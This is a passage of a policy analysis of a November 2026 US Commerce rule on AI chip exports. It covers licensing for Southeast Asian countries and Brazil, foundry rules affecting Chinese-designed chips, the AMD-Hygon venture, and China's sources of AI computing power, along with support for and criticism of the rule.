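Under the same rule, companies need an export license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted to other users too high in these countries. It can add more countries to the list. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

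The requirement does not apply to chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on December 1, 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore keep buying chips without an export license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both need a license to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company.

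BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The rule would have limited how many AI chips most countries could import and controlled exports of some advanced AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Gayed notes that the control on weights is now gone. The earlier export license requirements for AI chips apply again to China and the other countries that were restricted before 2025.

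### Chips designed in China and made elsewhere

The November rule's foundry provisions matter most for joint ventures. BIS removed two of the three ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries. 이형두 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, that a foundry or packaging firm can no longer rely on the transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another restricted country. The same applies to designers in the five added countries. Only approved and authorized designers remain exempt, and a company based in China cannot be either.

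The largest Dhyana server chip from AMD's first venture had four pieces of silicon, each with about 4.8 billion transistors, for a total of about 19.2 billion. GlobalFoundries made them on a 14-nanometer process with non-planar transistors. If the January 2025 version had applied, and the partners had not been on the Entity List, GlobalFoundries could have packaged the chips outside China, confirmed the transistor count and delivered them without an export license. Under the November 2026 version, it would have had to presume that they were AI chips, although their TPP was far below the limit.

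AMD is an approved designer and designed the core of the Dhyana processor, so the partners might have argued that AMD was the chip's real designer. BIS would have had good reason to disagree, because HMC built the final design and ordered the silicon.

An American firm may therefore still be able to share an ordinary server processor design with a Chinese venture without an export license, but the venture will have trouble getting the chip made at a modern foreign foundry, which makes the design much less valuable. The venture could use a Chinese foundry, where BIS has little power to enforce its rules, but it would have to compete for limited capacity and would probably get a slower chip. It could also use an older process, since the presumption does not apply to chips with flat transistors made above 16 nanometers.

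The controls also burden companies with no connection to China. A small Singaporean designer of network chips, for example, can no longer rely on a transistor count and may have to wait for BIS approval. 이형두 reports concern in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and local packaging firms will lose work. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean.

### IP licenses, design services and joint ventures

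BIS lists four changes in its summary of the November rule: the control on data centers, the five added countries, the narrower exemptions for foundries, and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. None deals specifically with IP licenses, design services or joint ventures, so an IP license on its own remains outside the EAR.

The rule affects some of these deals indirectly. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement for the five added countries covers software and technology related to AI chips as well as the chips themselves. A firm that sends accelerator design files to a venture in Malaysia may now need an export license, as it would for a venture in China. BIS kept an exception for companies that develop or produce AI chips outside China, but the 2025 text of the exception excluded any company with a Chinese parent.

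BIS also expects data centers, foundries and exporters to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls part of a customer. A Chinese stake does not by itself trigger the export license requirement, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A design company in Taiwan with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder and a Taiwanese parent could apparently still be an authorized designer. The foundry would have to look into the shareholder, but under the rule it would judge the findings itself.

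BIS could use its rules for data centers as a model for controlling designs that companies already hold, such as those AMD's partners had after June 2019. It has now named a prohibited use for AI chips and made the owner responsible if the use changes later. It could do the same for licensed designs, for example by requiring a new export license if a server processor venture started to develop AI accelerators. This would be harder to enforce, because a design company in Chengdu may already have everything it needs, while a data center operator in Singapore wants to keep buying American chips and can lose access to them.

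### China's other sources of AI computing power

A new joint venture would take years to produce an AI chip, and Chinese companies have had four quicker sources of computing power. The third column uses the available figures to roughly estimate the size of each source in TPP, which ignores memory, connections and software and so doesn't show how useful the computing power is.

| Source | Best available figure | Approximate TPP |
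|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 879,868 chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026 | 13.9 billion, if all were H200s |
| Smuggling | About 140,000 chips in 2024, within a very wide range | 2.2 billion, if all were H100s |
| Rented capacity | About 2,300 chips in the INF Tech case | 83 million, with no reliable total for all rentals |
| Domestic chips | About 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C planned for 2026 | 7.5 billion |

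Licensed imports could be the largest source, but the deliveries are unconfirmed. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in. The US policy from that month also sets conditions on exports (Federal Register, 2026). A laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker sells to American customers. The buyer must also stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

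The smuggling figure comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who thought the number of chips smuggled in 2024 could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Information has since reported more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, which it linked to Huang's personal ties. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 230,000 chips, so the higher estimates of smuggling are not absurd. But the sales may not all have involved smuggling, and they may have included other equipment.

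Rented capacity was probably the easiest source to use, since it was legal and the customer had no hardware to hide. It is also the source the United States can cut off fastest, because a data center operator can end a customer's access the same day. BIS can't recover smuggled chips or take back design knowledge that Chinese engineers already have.

The joint ventures contributed to China's domestic supply of AI chips. Hygon's accelerators began with AMD technology, but their share of that supply is unknown. Huawei, which is much better known for AI chips, designed its own accelerators. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei hoped to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, though such plans often slip.

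Manufacturing capacity and memory supply limit China's AI chip output more than design ability does. Several Chinese companies can design a competitive accelerator, but they can't have it made at TSMC, and in 2026 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory hurt Hygon's sales. Another design venture like AMD's would add little to China's supply of AI computing today. A venture that taught a Chinese company advanced packaging or memory production would probably add more, because it would help every Chinese chip designer.

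In 2016, by contrast, few Chinese companies had taken a high-end processor from design to production, but a modern foreign foundry would make one for them. The joint ventures supplied the scarce design expertise, and much of it had reached China before the later controls on designs took effect.

### Support for the rule and criticism of it

BIS calls the remote access control "a logical extension of existing controls". This is a strong argument, because exporters already needed a license to send AI chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere, and it made little sense to let the same company rent the same chips without limit. In *Nvidia*, a short piece in the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) agreed that the restriction was good and overdue but asked whether Beijing would retaliate.

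That risk is real, given China's response to the Affiliates Rule. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, five weeks before existing data centers must have export licenses. The Trump administration could suspend this rule in a deal, as it did the Affiliates Rule.

Some criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, although BIS administers the EAR. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not make the rule wrong, but BIS's staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

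Morrison Foerster objects more specifically to BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies, calling them "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion had good reason to think they were acting legally. BIS would have a stronger case if it applied the restriction only to their future conduct. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force.

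Southeast Asian data centers have the most to lose from US limits on Chinese access to chips overseas. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted that such limits would mean more compliance work for them. The final rule went further and required export licenses for their own chip purchases. Chinese companies are important customers in the region, and operators now have to find out who ultimately owns each one.

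Gayed likes the rule for a different reason: he sees it mainly as deregulation, because it ends the worldwide limits on AI chips and favors American cloud companies in five fast-growing markets. The same article recommends Nvidia's shares, but he is right about the advantage for American companies. That advantage is a drawback if BIS wants help from Singapore or Malaysia, because their companies now face a requirement that their American competitors don't.

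The rule may also push Chinese companies toward sources that are harder to control. A company that loses access to a rented cluster in Malaysia can apply to import H200s, buy smuggled chips or order more from Huawei and Hygon. More orders would bring Chinese chipmakers money and experience, as government demand for domestic processors did for Hygon after 2019. But Chinese factories probably can't make enough chips in the next few years to replace the computing power lost under the rule, and that shortage is the best argument for having the rule now.
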